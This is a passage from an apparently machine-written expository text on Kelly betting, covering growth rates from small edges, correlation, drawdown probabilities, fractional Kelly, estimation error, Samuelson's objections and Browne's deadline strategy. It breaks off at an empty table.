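An adviser who sees the outcome itself can do better. The first bits of advice then raise the growth rate one for one, provided the investor's best portfolio without advice holds at least two assets. Barron and Cover's example of a worthless bit does not meet this condition, because the investor in it holds only one asset.

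These diminishing returns apply to learning more detail about a single signal, but a second, independent source of weak evidence can add almost as much as the first.

### Why a doubled edge quarters the doubling time

Suppose a bettor wins an even-money bet with probability ½ + e, so that the edge and the Kelly fraction are both 2e. For small stakes, growth is close to the edge times the stake, minus half the square of the stake:

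g ≈ 2e × 2e − (2e)²/2 = 2e²

A larger e helps the bettor by raising both the profit per dollar staked and the share of the bankroll worth staking.

| Chance of winning | Bits per bet | Growth rate per bet | 2e² | Bets per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.00029 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 3,466 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 866 |
| 54% | 0.0046 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 216 |
| 58% | 0.019 | 0.0129 | 0.0128 | 54 |
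| 80% | 0.28 | 0.193 | 0.180 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 |

Small edges contain very little information. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) calculate that a forecast that explains 1% of the variance of returns carries about 0.005 natural units of information, roughly as much as a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. They note that forecasts of daily share returns typically explain less than that.

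Under the square law, a forecaster also gains by knowing which of their forecasts are good. Compare two people who each forecast the outcomes of 100 even-money bets, one after another, and are right 53 times on average. The first has a 53% chance of being right each time, and betting on all 100 gives a total growth of 0.18. The second has a 50% chance on 90 of the bets and an 80% chance on the other ten. If this person bets only on those ten, the total growth is 1.93, almost 11 times as much. Hirono and Hidaka find the same effect in a game where the chance that a coin flips over varies from round to round. A player who can observe this chance before betting gains more when it varies more.

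### The number of bets and their correlation

A forecaster with a small edge can compensate by betting often. Someone who finds ten bets a day like the 53% coin, and places them one after another, doubles their money in 39 days. With only one such bet a day, doubling takes more than a year.

Bets held at the same time can work just as well if they are independent. In Sharma's model, the best growth rate for independent bets is the risk-free rate plus half the sum of their squared Sharpe ratios. If there are N such bets, each now with Sharpe ratio s, then S² = Ns² and growth above the risk-free rate is Ns²/2, so a hundred bets produce a hundred times as much of this growth as one.

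Correlation changes this drastically. Let r now be the correlation between any two of the bets, rather than the interest rate. If each bet has the same expected excess return m and standard deviation σ, then N equal positions earn Nm in total, with a variance of Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)r). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

S² = Ns² / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches s²/r and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.05, no number of bets is worth more than 20 independent ones. The table shows the doubling time in years for bets with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 each, assuming no interest on cash and no limit on leverage.

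| Number of bets | Independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.78 | 3.1 |

A forecaster who uses one model for every bet should expect some correlation, because an error in the model affects many bets in the same direction. The ceiling on growth disappears, however, if the correlation comes from a shared risk that the trader can hedge cheaply, such as the direction of the whole stock market. The remaining parts of the bets are then independent, and growth rises with N again. Thorp's partnership did something like this when it bought and sold related securities against each other.

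Simultaneous bets also use up borrowing limits. Suppose each bet in the table has a standard deviation of 20% a year and an expected excess return of 6%. The Kelly position in one bet is then 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 times the trader's capital, and 100 independent bets require positions totaling 150 times capital. If brokers allow a total of only ten times capital, the trader can put a tenth of their capital into each bet. The expected return is then 60% a year, the variance is 0.04, and the growth rate is 0.58 instead of 4.5. The doubling time rises from eight weeks to 14 months. A thousand bets would hardly help, since diversification can only remove the 0.02 that variance subtracts from growth. Sharma notes that the simple formula for the best portfolio no longer applies once there are limits on leverage and short selling.

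### What perfect foresight could earn

In Ankirchner and colleagues' model, a perfect forecaster's growth rate has no limit, because exact knowledge of a future price contains infinitely many bits and the forecaster can borrow as much as necessary to use them. With limited leverage, the growth rate can't exceed the expected logarithmic return of the best available position, however much the forecaster knows.

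If a share moves up or down by 1% each day with equal probability, a trader who always knows the direction in advance can buy before each rise and sell short before each fall. Without leverage, the trader's wealth grows by ln(1.01) = 0.00995 a day and doubles in about 70 days. With tenfold leverage, it grows by ln(1.10) = 0.0953 a day and doubles in about seven. The trader receives one bit of information a day in both cases, but without leverage each bit yields only 0.014 doublings. Leverage of 100 would make the trade equivalent to Kelly's even-money bet, since a 1% move would either double the trader's capital or wipe it out. With leverage above 100, a wrong call would lose more than the trader owns, so a lender who didn't know about the foresight would have good reason to refuse the loan.

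Better opportunities raise the maximum growth rate. If the trader can choose among hundreds of shares, and the biggest riser gains 5% each day, wealth doubles in 14 days without leverage. Forecasting over shorter periods also raises the maximum. In a market where successive moves are independent, a share that moves 1% a day moves about 0.32% in a tenth of a day. Someone who calls all ten of these moves correctly each day doubles their money in 22 days rather than 70, before costs. Trading costs take a larger part of each gain as the moves become smaller, which limits how short the forecasts can usefully be.

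Limits on leverage also narrow the gap in growth between perfect and mediocre forecasters. A trader who predicts the direction of the daily 1% move correctly 53% of the time needs leverage of 6 to reach the coin's full growth rate of 0.0018 a day. Without leverage, the trader's capital grows at 0.00055 a day and doubles in about 1,260 trading days, or five years. The perfect forecaster has 385 times as much information about each day's move, but without leverage their capital grows only 18 times as fast.

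## Drawdowns, overbetting and mistaken estimates of the edge

A bettor who stakes the Kelly fraction ends up richer than rivals in the long run, but typically loses half of their money many times before then. How often this happens depends on the size of the stake relative to the Kelly fraction. Bettors can only estimate that fraction because they don't know their exact edge, so many bet less than their estimate, which is called fractional Kelly. Let c be the stake as a multiple of the Kelly fraction. Full Kelly is c = 1, half Kelly is c = ½, and c above 1 is overbetting.

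### Losses measured from the starting sum

Suppose a trader can adjust positions at any moment, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of S and earns no interest on cash. At c times the Kelly fraction, the logarithm of the trader's wealth grows by an average of g = S²(c − c²/2) a year, with a variance of c²S². Growth is highest at full Kelly (c = 1), where g is S²/2. Other values of c give c(2 − c) times that maximum, so half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth.

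Let W be the trader's wealth as a multiple of the starting sum. To find the chance that W ever falls to some fraction x, take a negative power of it, W^(−k), which is large when wealth is small. The logarithm of wealth is normally distributed in this model, so the average of W^(−k) after t years is

exp(−kgt + k²c²S²t/2)

The two terms cancel, and the average stays at 1 forever, if

k = 2g/(c²S²) = 2/c − 1

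Now suppose the trader stops if wealth ever falls to x. The average of W^(−k) is still 1. With probability P the trader stops, and W^(−k) equals x^(−k). Otherwise wealth eventually grows without limit, and W^(−k) shrinks to zero. So P × x^(−k) = 1, which gives

P = x^k = x^(2/c − 1)

Thorp reaches the same formula from the theory of random walks. At full Kelly k is 1, so the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting sum is x. That gives a 50% chance of losing half the starting sum and a 10% chance of losing 90% of it. At half Kelly k is 3, and the chances drop to 12.5% and 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the Sharpe ratio, so a better forecaster betting full Kelly still has a 50% chance of losing half the starting sum at some point, but gets through the dangerous early period sooner.

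The result for full Kelly is an upper limit when bets are separate and of any size, and the bettor's chance of ever falling to a fraction x of their starting money is at most x. This is because no rival who starts with the same amount has more than a 1/λ chance of ever being λ times as rich as the Kelly bettor. Someone who keeps all their money in cash is one such rival, and they are 1/x times as rich when the Kelly bettor has fallen to x.

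Interest on cash reduces the risk of large losses. In Thorp's S&P 500 example, with a risk-free rate of 6%, the full-Kelly investor has a 24% chance of ever losing half the starting sum.

Thorp also calculates the chance of doubling the money before halving it, which is two in three at full Kelly and eight in nine at half Kelly. Smaller stakes also shorten the wait for a reliable profit. If full Kelly yields a growth rate of 10% a year, it takes 80 years for the chance of being ahead of the starting sum to reach 98%. At half Kelly it takes about 36 years, even though growth is slower. (Thorp's own figure of 27 years assumes that half Kelly also grows at 10%.)

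### Falls from a peak

A bettor who turns $1,000 into $1 million and then drops to $500,000 has lost half a million dollars, but still has far more than the starting sum. As a bankroll grows over a long period, most of the painful losses are drops from a peak that still leave the bettor ahead.

Thorp gives a formula for the chance of reaching a higher level y before falling to a lower level x, both measured as multiples of current wealth:

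(1 − x^k) / (1 − (x/y)^k)

Suppose wealth has just reached a new peak, and let y be higher by a tiny amount ε on the logarithmic scale. The chance of falling to x before reaching y is then about εk/(x^(−k) − 1). A climb of M natural-log units contains M/ε such steps, so the expected number of falls is

Mk / (x^(−k) − 1)

Each fall counts once, however deep it gets, and the next can't begin until wealth regains its old peak. For a millionfold climb, M = ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. With x = ½, the formula gives 13.8 × 1/(2 − 1), or about 14 halvings, at full Kelly, and 13.8 × 3/(8 − 1), or about 6, at half Kelly.

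| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving the starting sum | Expected halvings from a peak in a millionfold climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 44% | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| ½ | 75% | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| ¾ | 94% | 31% | 10.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 13.8 |
| 1½ | 75% | 79% | 17.7 |

The full-Kelly trader should also expect one or two falls of 90% from a peak. At half Kelly, the chance of at least one such fall is about 4%. The chance of completing the climb without ever falling by half from a peak is one in a million at full Kelly and about one in 370 at half Kelly.

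A larger edge makes wealth grow faster but not more smoothly. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, a millionfold gain at full Kelly takes about 28 years, and wealth halves every two years on average. With a ratio of 2, the same gain takes about seven years, and wealth halves every six months on average. A fund that manages other people's money may not survive these halvings, since investors often withdraw after losses.

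In *Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments*, the physicists Maslov and Zhang calculate how much of the time an investor spends below the previous peak. They define a drawdown D as peak wealth divided by current wealth, so D is 2 when half the money is gone. In the long run, the share of time in which D exceeds a large value y is proportional to y^(−k). When trading is continuous, the share is exactly y^(−k), with k equal to 1 for a full-Kelly trader and 3 for a half-Kelly trader. The full-Kelly trader therefore has less than half of their peak wealth half of the time, and the half-Kelly trader one eighth of the time.

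Maslov and Zhang prove that, for any distribution of returns, k equals 1 at full Kelly, the threshold at which the average of D becomes infinite. They also simulated investing in a share that rises 30% or falls 24.4% with equal probability. At the Kelly stake of 38% of the investor's capital, the drawdowns in about 500 million data points closely matched the predicted power law.

Maslov and Zhang's result agrees with the count of falls derived above, although their paper doesn't count separate falls. After a fall to x, wealth spends an average of (1 − x^k)/(gk) years below that level before regaining its peak. Multiplying this average by the number of falls and dividing by the M/g years the climb takes gives x^k, the share of time they report.

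### Simulations of 700 favourable bets

The formulas describe averages over all possible histories, while simulations show how widely individual results vary even when every bet is favorable. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation design that Ziemba and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A bettor starts with $1,000 and places 700 bets. The odds vary at random from even money to 5 to 1, and the chance of winning falls from 57% to 19% as the odds lengthen, so the edge is always 14%. The Kelly stake falls from 14% of the bankroll at even money to 2.8% at 5 to 1.

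In 1,000 runs, the median full-Kelly bettor finished with $17,269 and the median half-Kelly bettor with $8,043. The growth formula gives medians of about $16,900 and $8,400. The worst full-Kelly run ended with $18, a loss of more than 98% after 700 favourable bets. The worst half-Kelly run ended with $145. At full Kelly, 13% of runs finished without a profit, compared with 4.6% at half Kelly.

The best results were $483,883 at full Kelly and $111,770 at half Kelly, but these look too low. The stated odds imply that about 4% of full-Kelly runs would end above $1 million. MacLean, Thorp, Zhao and Ziemba repeated the simulation in 2011 with 2,000 runs, and 5.5% of their full-Kelly runs exceeded that amount. Their figures, which Ziemba reproduces, are more reliable for the extreme outcomes.

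| Stake | Worst result | Mean | Best result | Runs ending above $1,000 | Runs ending above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | $4 | $524,195 | $319 million | 88% | 24% |
| Three-quarter Kelly | $56 | $70,991 | $4.4 million | 93% | 14% |
| Half Kelly | $111 | $19,005 | $1.1 million | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| Quarter Kelly | $513 | $4,339 | $27,067 | 98% | 0% |

A single run accounts for 30% of the full-Kelly mean. The case for full Kelly rests on the last column, which shows that a bettor who needs a hundredfold gain within 700 bets has about a one in four chance of reaching it at full Kelly and one in forty at half Kelly. However, full Kelly also carries a larger chance of ending with less than the starting bankroll. These simulations assume that the bettor knows the exact probabilities, which is the most favourable assumption possible.

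### When the bettor misjudges the edge

Someone who believes the edge is c times its true size, and bets full Kelly on that belief, stakes c times the true Kelly fraction. The share of the maximum growth they get is therefore

c(2 − c) = 1 − (c − 1)²

The loss is the square of the relative error. An estimate that is 10% too high costs only 1% of the growth, and one that is 50% too high costs a quarter. If the bettor thinks the edge is twice its true size, nothing is left. At three times its true size, wealth shrinks three times as fast as it could have grown. (For large single bets the formula is only approximate.)

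Underestimating the edge by half reduces growth as much as overestimating it by half, but overestimating it is much riskier. A bettor who underestimates it has a 12.5% chance of ever falling to half the starting sum, compared with 79% for one who overestimates it.

Thorp expects estimates in the stock market to be too high more often than too low. Exceptional returns tend to fall back towards the average, and successful strategies attract money that erodes them. Rules and economic conditions also change. A pattern found by searching extensively through old data may also have been an accident. If a researcher tests 100 worthless strategies on five years of data, the best will show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 by luck. A trader who bets full Kelly on that figure has no edge, so the swings in their wealth produce a growth rate of about −0.63 a year. The trader typically loses half their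 money in 13 months.

Even an honest record gives only a rough estimate. If a trader measures a strategy's average return over T years, the error in the average has a standard deviation of s/√T, where s is the yearly standard deviation of returns. The average squared relative error is then 1/(S²T). Multiplying this by the maximum growth rate, S²/2, gives the expected cost of betting full Kelly on the estimate:

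expected loss of growth = 1/(2T) per year

With five years of data, the loss is 0.10 a year for any strategy. If the true Sharpe ratio is 1, growth drops from 0.50 to 0.40. If the ratio is 0.33, as for Thorp's stock index, growth drops from 0.056 above the risk-free rate to 0.044 below it, and the trader needs nine years of data to match the risk-free rate.

The same calculation gives a reason for fractional Kelly that doesn't depend on risk aversion. Expected growth is highest when the trader stakes a share S²T/(1 + S²T) of the estimated Kelly position. If the Sharpe ratio S is 1, this share is one half with a one-year record (T = 1) and five sixths with a five-year record. The trader can't apply the rule exactly because S is unknown, but the rule shows that a short record justifies a large reduction in the stake.

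Errors in estimating the average return matter far more than errors in estimating risk. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, cite a 1993 comparison by Chopra and Ziemba of errors in means, variances and covariances (which measure how assets move together). For an investor who maximises the logarithm of wealth, errors in variances did about 3 times as much damage as errors in covariances, and errors in means did about 100 times as much.

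In an example Thorp gives from 1997, his colleague Art Quaife used 63 months of data to calculate the Kelly portfolio for a company that could hold a stock index fund and two individual shares, one of them Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway. Without a borrowing limit, the portfolio was about 20 times the company's capital, with a calculated growth rate of 2.1 a year. Thorp says following this would have been foolish, because a 5% fall in the portfolio would have wiped out the capital. With a limit on borrowing, the calculated growth rate was 0.62, and it fell to 0.19 when Quaife replaced the recent averages with more cautious assumptions.

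Rare outcomes are especially hard to estimate, and a large stake can depend on them. Ziemba and MacLean describe fund manager Mohnish Pabrai's investment in Stewart Enterprises. The estimates were an 80% chance of at least doubling the money within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If the gain is exactly 100%, the Kelly stake is 97.5% of the bankroll, but Pabrai invested 10%. If the chance of losing everything were really 15%, and the chance of breaking even 5%, the investment would still have an edge of 65 cents per dollar, yet repeatedly staking 97.5% on such investments would shrink an investor's wealth.

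### Sudden losses and hidden correlations

The continuous formulas assume that a trader can cut a losing position before it does serious damage, which isn't possible when prices jump. Thorp applies the formulas to Berkshire Hathaway, assuming an average return of 20% a year and a standard deviation of 15%. The Kelly leverage is then 6.2, which would multiply the median investor's money by 2.9 million in 30 years, compared with 7,000 at a leverage of 2 and 288 without leverage. But a one-day fall of 23%, like that of October 1987, would cost an investor with leverage of 6.2 about 143% of their capital, leaving them in debt. Thorp considers such leverage inadvisable and treats 2 as the conservative choice.

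Markets have fat tails, meaning that large moves are more common than a normal distribution implies. This can greatly change the best stake even when the mean and standard deviation are correct. Suppose a strategy earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 10.5%, and part of that risk is a 15% one-day loss that occurs once in 20 years on average. The standard formula gives a leverage of 9 and growth of 0.45 a year, but at that leverage the first crash bankrupts the trader. If the calculation includes the crash, the best leverage is 5.7 and growth is 0.35 a year. Even then, the trader loses 85% of their capital on the day of the crash.

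Trading too rarely has a similar effect. Ziemba and MacLean report a simulation of 3,000 investors who hold shares and Treasury bills for 40 years and adjust their holdings once a year. Shares return 10.2% on average with a standard deviation of 20.3%, and bills return 3.9%. The Kelly position is to hold shares worth about 1.5 times the investor's capital. The average results imply that each investor started with $1,000. At 1.05 times Kelly, 1% of investors finished with less than $50 or in debt. That rose to 10% at 1.31 times Kelly and 27% at 1.57 times. The simulated returns were normally distributed, and fat tails would have made the losses worse.

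A trader can also overbet by treating correlated bets as independent. Suppose there are N equally good bets, and every pair has a correlation of r. Someone who ignores the correlation stakes 1 + (N − 1)r times the Kelly amount on each. With 21 bets and a correlation of only 0.05, that is twice the Kelly amount, which eliminates growth. With 100 bets it is almost 6 times, and the losses are ruinous. Thorp cites an estimated correlation of 0.5 between two blackjack hands at the same table, so a player who treats them as independent stakes 1.5 times the Kelly amount on each.

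Ziemba and MacLean warn that correlations measured in quiet periods are a poor guide, because correlations approach 1 when markets suddenly turn bad. The best-known example is the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. It began 1998 with just under $5 billion of capital and about $125 billion of assets, most of them bought with borrowed money. At that leverage, a 4% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the capital. The fund had spread its bets over many countries and types of security, but after Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August, most of those bets lost money together. The fund lost 44% of its capital that month. In September, fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse and took 90% ownership of the fund.

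### Betting less, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to bet a fixed share of the estimated Kelly fraction. Thorp recommends between half and full Kelly, which gives up at most a quarter of the growth if the estimate is right. If the true edge is only half the estimate, a bettor who stakes half the estimated Kelly fraction is betting full Kelly and gets the maximum growth, while one who stakes all of it gets none. Ziemba also advises in his lectures to bet less when in doubt. According to Thorp, most gamblers and investors he knew of strongly preferred half Kelly or something close to it.

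Half Kelly lengthens the time needed to reach any target by a third. Someone who wants to multiply a small sum a millionfold at a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need 37 years instead of 28. That delay is modest given that half Kelly also reduces the expected number of halvings from 14 to 6 and protects against an edge that turns out to be smaller than estimated.

A bettor can also start from the loss they are willing to risk. Suppose they want the chance of ever falling to a fraction α of the starting sum to be no more than β. In continuous trading, that chance is α^k, so k must be at least

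λ = ln β / ln α

and the largest allowed stake is 2/(1 + λ) times Kelly. For a chance of at most 10% of ever losing 30%, λ is 6.46. The trader must bet 27% of the Kelly fraction and keeps 46% of the growth, so reaching a target takes more than twice as long. Half Kelly isn't cautious enough for this limit, because it leaves a 34% chance of a 30% loss.

With many bets to choose from, shrinking all of them equally may give up more growth than necessary. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, look for the combination of bets with the highest growth rate that satisfies the drawdown limit. The exact chance of a drawdown is hard to calculate, so they replace the limit with a simpler condition. If R is the factor by which one round of bets multiplies wealth W, the average of R^(−λ) must be at most 1. The average of W^(−λ) then never rises above its starting value of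 1. Since W^(−λ) would exceed α^(−λ) if wealth fell below α, the chance of this is less than α^λ, which is β. Standard optimisation software can find the best bets under this condition. The same condition, with an equals sign, determines the exponent in Maslov and Zhang's power law, so it also limits how much time the bettor spends far below a previous peak.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, some of them extreme. They simulated 10,000 histories of about 100 rounds each and limited the chance of losing 30% of the starting sum to 10%.

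| Method | Growth rate per round | Chance of losing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0.062 | 40% |
| Risk-constrained, guaranteed to meet the limit | 0.043 | 7% |
| Risk-constrained, adjusted to come close to the limit | 0.047 | 10% |
| Fractional Kelly | about 0.035 | 10% |

At the same risk, the constrained method kept 76% of the full-Kelly growth rate and fractional Kelly about 56%. Full Kelly put much of the money on a single bet, and fractional Kelly keeps those proportions, while the constrained method spread the money more widely. In a second test, with returns more like those of shares, the two methods did equally well, each growing at about 0.043 per round compared with 0.077 for full Kelly. For a single win-or-lose bet the two methods are identical, because the only way to reduce the risk is to stake less.

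In both tests, the bettor knew the true probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if the edge is smaller, or the correlations are higher, than the bettor assumed.

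## The dispute over growth as a goal, and betting to meet a deadline

A bettor who knows the exact edge still has to choose a goal. The Kelly rule suits people who want the fastest growth over a long run of bets. The American economist Paul Samuelson argued for more than forty years that nobody else has a mathematical reason to follow it. The dispute matters in practice to anyone who needs a particular sum by a particular date, because the best stakes for that goal can differ greatly from Kelly's.

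### Samuelson's objection

Over lunch, Samuelson once offered a colleague a favourable bet on a coin toss. According to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, the colleague refused but said he would happily take 100 such bets. Suppose each bet wins $200 or loses $100. A hundred of them earn $5,000 on average, with about a one in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson objected that virtual certainty isn't complete certainty, and that the unlikely loss would be very large, here up to $10,000. If the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, he should refuse the hundredth bet, therefore the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first.

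Few people would refuse this bet at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts it if they own more than $200. Ross (1999) showed that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. But Samuelson was still right that a high chance of ending ahead doesn't settle whether a gamble is worth taking.

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, applied this point to the Kelly rule. He accepted that a Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence richer than someone who follows a different rule, but denied that this makes the rule best for people whose utility isn't logarithmic. As a counterexample, he showed that for anyone whose utility is proportional to a power of wealth, the Kelly rule is worse than the best strategy over any finite number of bets and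 never becomes a good approximation to it.

In his letters to Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated this with three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet. In each round they can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a stock that turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. The table's value columns give the guaranteed multiple of current wealth that each investor considers as good as one round of the gamble.

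| Investor | Utility of wealth w | Best share in the stock | Value of own choice | Value of Dick's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | √w | 100% | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Dick | ln w | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Harriet | −1/w | 22% | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Dick bets full Kelly. If Tom or Harriet copies him, each loses 10% of their wealth per round by their own measure. The losses compound to 65% after ten rounds and almost everything after a hundred. For Harriet, Dick's portfolio is worth no more than cash, however long she plays. Yet after 100 rounds Dick has a 96% chance of being richer than Harriet and a 99.96% chance of being richer than Tom. Both can be true because Harriet's measure gives great weight to the histories in which Dick loses most of his money, and Tom's to the rare ones in which Tom becomes enormously rich.

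Tom stakes twice the Kelly fraction, where growth is zero in this game, so his wealth swings widely but never reaches zero. Ziemba's claim that Tom will eventually go bankrupt is therefore too strong. Tom takes far more risk than Dick for no extra growth, and most people would think him reckless, but his choices are consistent with what he wants.

Samuelson returned to the argument in 1979 with *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, which he wrote almost entirely in words of one syllable. He began by conceding that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

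### The replies

Kelly granted much of this in his original paper, writing that if the game stops after N bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune. He based his case on a game that never ends, in which the Kelly bettor is certain to take a permanent lead over anyone who stakes a different fixed share of their money. This theorem gives no date by which the lead becomes permanent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* presents theory and evidence that the wait can be quite long for risky investments, such as many business ventures, and moderate when risk is low.

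Kelly also had a reason to avoid utility functions. He wanted to measure the value of a communication channel, and a utility function would have made the answer depend on things unrelated to the channel. Algoet and Cover make a more practical argument. They accept that maximising expected utility is appropriate for an investor with well-defined preferences, but think utilities are hard to assess and that many investors would prefer a more objective criterion. This is a good argument for people who don't know what they want from their money, but it doesn't apply to Harriet, because she knows what she wants.

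The most important later result, in Bell and Cover's *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980), concerns the short run. Two investors each start with one unit of capital, and each wants to end with more than the other. Before investing, each may exchange the unit for a random sum with an average of one. The best plan is to exchange it for a sum that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, then invest that sum in the Kelly portfolio.

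To prove this, let R be the opponent's final wealth divided by the Kelly portfolio's final wealth from one unit. The opponent wins if R is larger than U, which has a chance of at most R/2 for any given R. R averages at most 1 for any opponent, so the opponent's overall chance of winning is at most one half.

The result depends on the random exchange, because without it a rival who stakes slightly more than 6% on the 53% coin is ahead of the Kelly bettor after one toss 53% of the time. In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988), Bell and Cover extended the result to many other payoffs and to repeated play, and concluded that there is "no essential conflict between good short-term and long-run performance". This is also a theorem, but it applies to investors who want to do well relative to an opponent with the same opportunities, which is a preference, just as wanting a safe retirement is.

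Stiffelman's *Investing is Compression* (2026) relies heavily on Bell and Cover's work to argue that Samuelson was wrong and that maximising logarithmic growth is "the objectively optimal way to invest". Stiffelman gives three reasons. The first, that it maximises long-term wealth, is true in Breiman's sense. The second, that it minimises the risk of ruin, is wrong if ruin means a large loss, since a full-Kelly trader is four times as likely as a half-Kelly trader to lose half the starting sum at some point. If ruin means having exactly nothing, anyone who always stakes a fixed share below 100% on win-or-lose bets avoids it equally well. The third is that it is competitively optimal "even over the short term", but Stiffelman does not mention the random exchange.

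Stiffelman also shows that when an investor tests two strategies on the same past data, the difference in their growth measures, in bits, how much closer one is to the best portfolio than the other. This result is useful to someone who has already chosen growth as the goal, but it can't justify that choice.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends growth as the right average for a gambler with a single, irreversible history, and warns that the arbitrariness of utility "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". Tom illustrates the worry. But irreversibility is at least as good a reason for Harriet's caution, because if she lost most of her savings, she couldn't go back and try again.

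Ziemba wrote his reply partly because the investment firm Fidelity asked him in 2011 to explain Samuelson's objections, which he thinks are part of the reason mainstream finance rarely uses the Kelly rule. He concedes more than the other defenders, agreeing that the rule maximises only logarithmic utility and that no run is long enough to guarantee a good result. Samuelson and the economist Robert Merton also objected that the limit of expected utility over an endless game isn't itself an expected utility. Ziemba answers that other researchers have derived the rule from preferences over infinite sequences of wealth, and that the question has little bearing on investing for a long but finite time.

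Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz on where the two sides differ. If people care about final wealth, and their utility function stays the same as the game gets longer, Samuelson is right however long the game is. If they care about the growth rate they achieve, the Kelly rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer. For example, growing at 10% a year instead of 9% is the same improvement in growth rate over a decade as over a century, but it multiplies final wealth by 1.1 over the decade and by 2.5 over the century. Samuelson considered the growth rate an arbitrary thing to maximise, and no theorem can show that it isn't.

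In practice the two sides favored similar stakes. Samuelson suggested to Ziemba that Harriet's utility fits the data better than Dick's. For a trader who can adjust positions continuously, the best strategy under Harriet's utility is exactly half Kelly, which many Kelly investors also prefer.

### Bold play

A forecaster who needs $1 billion by a fixed date, and has little use for $100 million, has preferences unlike those of Tom, Dick or Harriet. The forecaster's utility is 1 if they reach the goal and 0 otherwise. Samuelson's 1971 paper covers utilities of this kind, which have an upper limit and a finite value at zero wealth. Staking a fixed share of wealth is not the best plan for this forecaster. The best plan usually takes more risk than Kelly when the forecaster is poor and less when they are rich.

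Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied an extreme case in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Suppose a gambler has $100, needs $800, and can only bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. Dubins and Savage proved that no plan beats "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. With bold play, the gambler must win three times in a row, which has a probability of 10.6%. If the game were fair, the best chance would be $100/$800, or 12.5%. A gambler who bets $1 at a time has a chance of about one in 10^32, because losses from the house edge add up over thousands of spins.

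A gambler with an edge benefits from patience. Someone who bets $1 at a time on the 53% coin is almost certain to turn $100 into $800, but needs about 11,700 tosses on average. With only three tosses, they would have to bet everything each time and would have a 15% chance of success. A deadline can therefore make bold play the best plan even when the bets are favourable.

### Browne's formula

Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the best strategy for a trader who can adjust positions continuously. Let x be the starting sum, C the goal, T the number of years available and S the yearly Sharpe ratio, and suppose cash earns no interest. Let K be the factor by which full Kelly multiplies money by the deadline. Its logarithm is

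ln K = S²T/2 + S√T × Z

where Z measures luck and follows the standard normal distribution. Whatever the trader does, the average of their final wealth divided by K is at most x. This works like a price list, with 1/K as the price today of a dollar that arrives only in a given history. Dollars are cheap in histories where Kelly bettors do well and expensive where they do badly.

A trader who cares only about reaching C should therefore buy C dollars in the cheapest histories and nothing in the others. They end with C if Z is above some level −a, and with zero otherwise. If Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the chance that Z falls below a given number, the chance of success is Φ(a). The cost is C times the average of 1/K over the successful histories (counting the others as zero), which works out as C × Φ(a − S√T). Setting this equal to x and solving for a gives the best possible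 chance:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(x/C) + S√T)

Without an edge, the chance is x/C, the same limit as in a fair casino, but with an edge it rises with the square root of the time available.

The right stake changes constantly. Let w be the trader's current wealth and τ the number of years left, and let φ be the height of the normal curve. As a multiple of the Kelly stake, the trader should bet

φ(Φ⁻¹(w/C)) / ((w/C) × S√τ)

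The table gives this multiple for a Sharpe ratio of 2.

| Share of the goal already reached | One year left | One month left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A trader who is close to the goal protects what they have, but one who is far behind near the deadline bets much more than the Kelly fraction, because any amount short of the goal is worthless to them.

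### A millionfold gain at a Sharpe ratio of 2

To turn $1,000 into $1 billion, a trader needs to multiply their money by a million. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75, so the chance of success reaches 50% when 2√T = 4.75, which is after about 5.6 years. A full-Kelly trader who stops at the goal has an even chance of having reached it after about 6.4 years. (The average time is longer, 6.9 years, and no strategy has a shorter one.)

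The next table shows the chance of success by various dates. The deadline trader follows a different plan for each date.

| Years available | Full Kelly | Deadline strategy |
|---|---|---|
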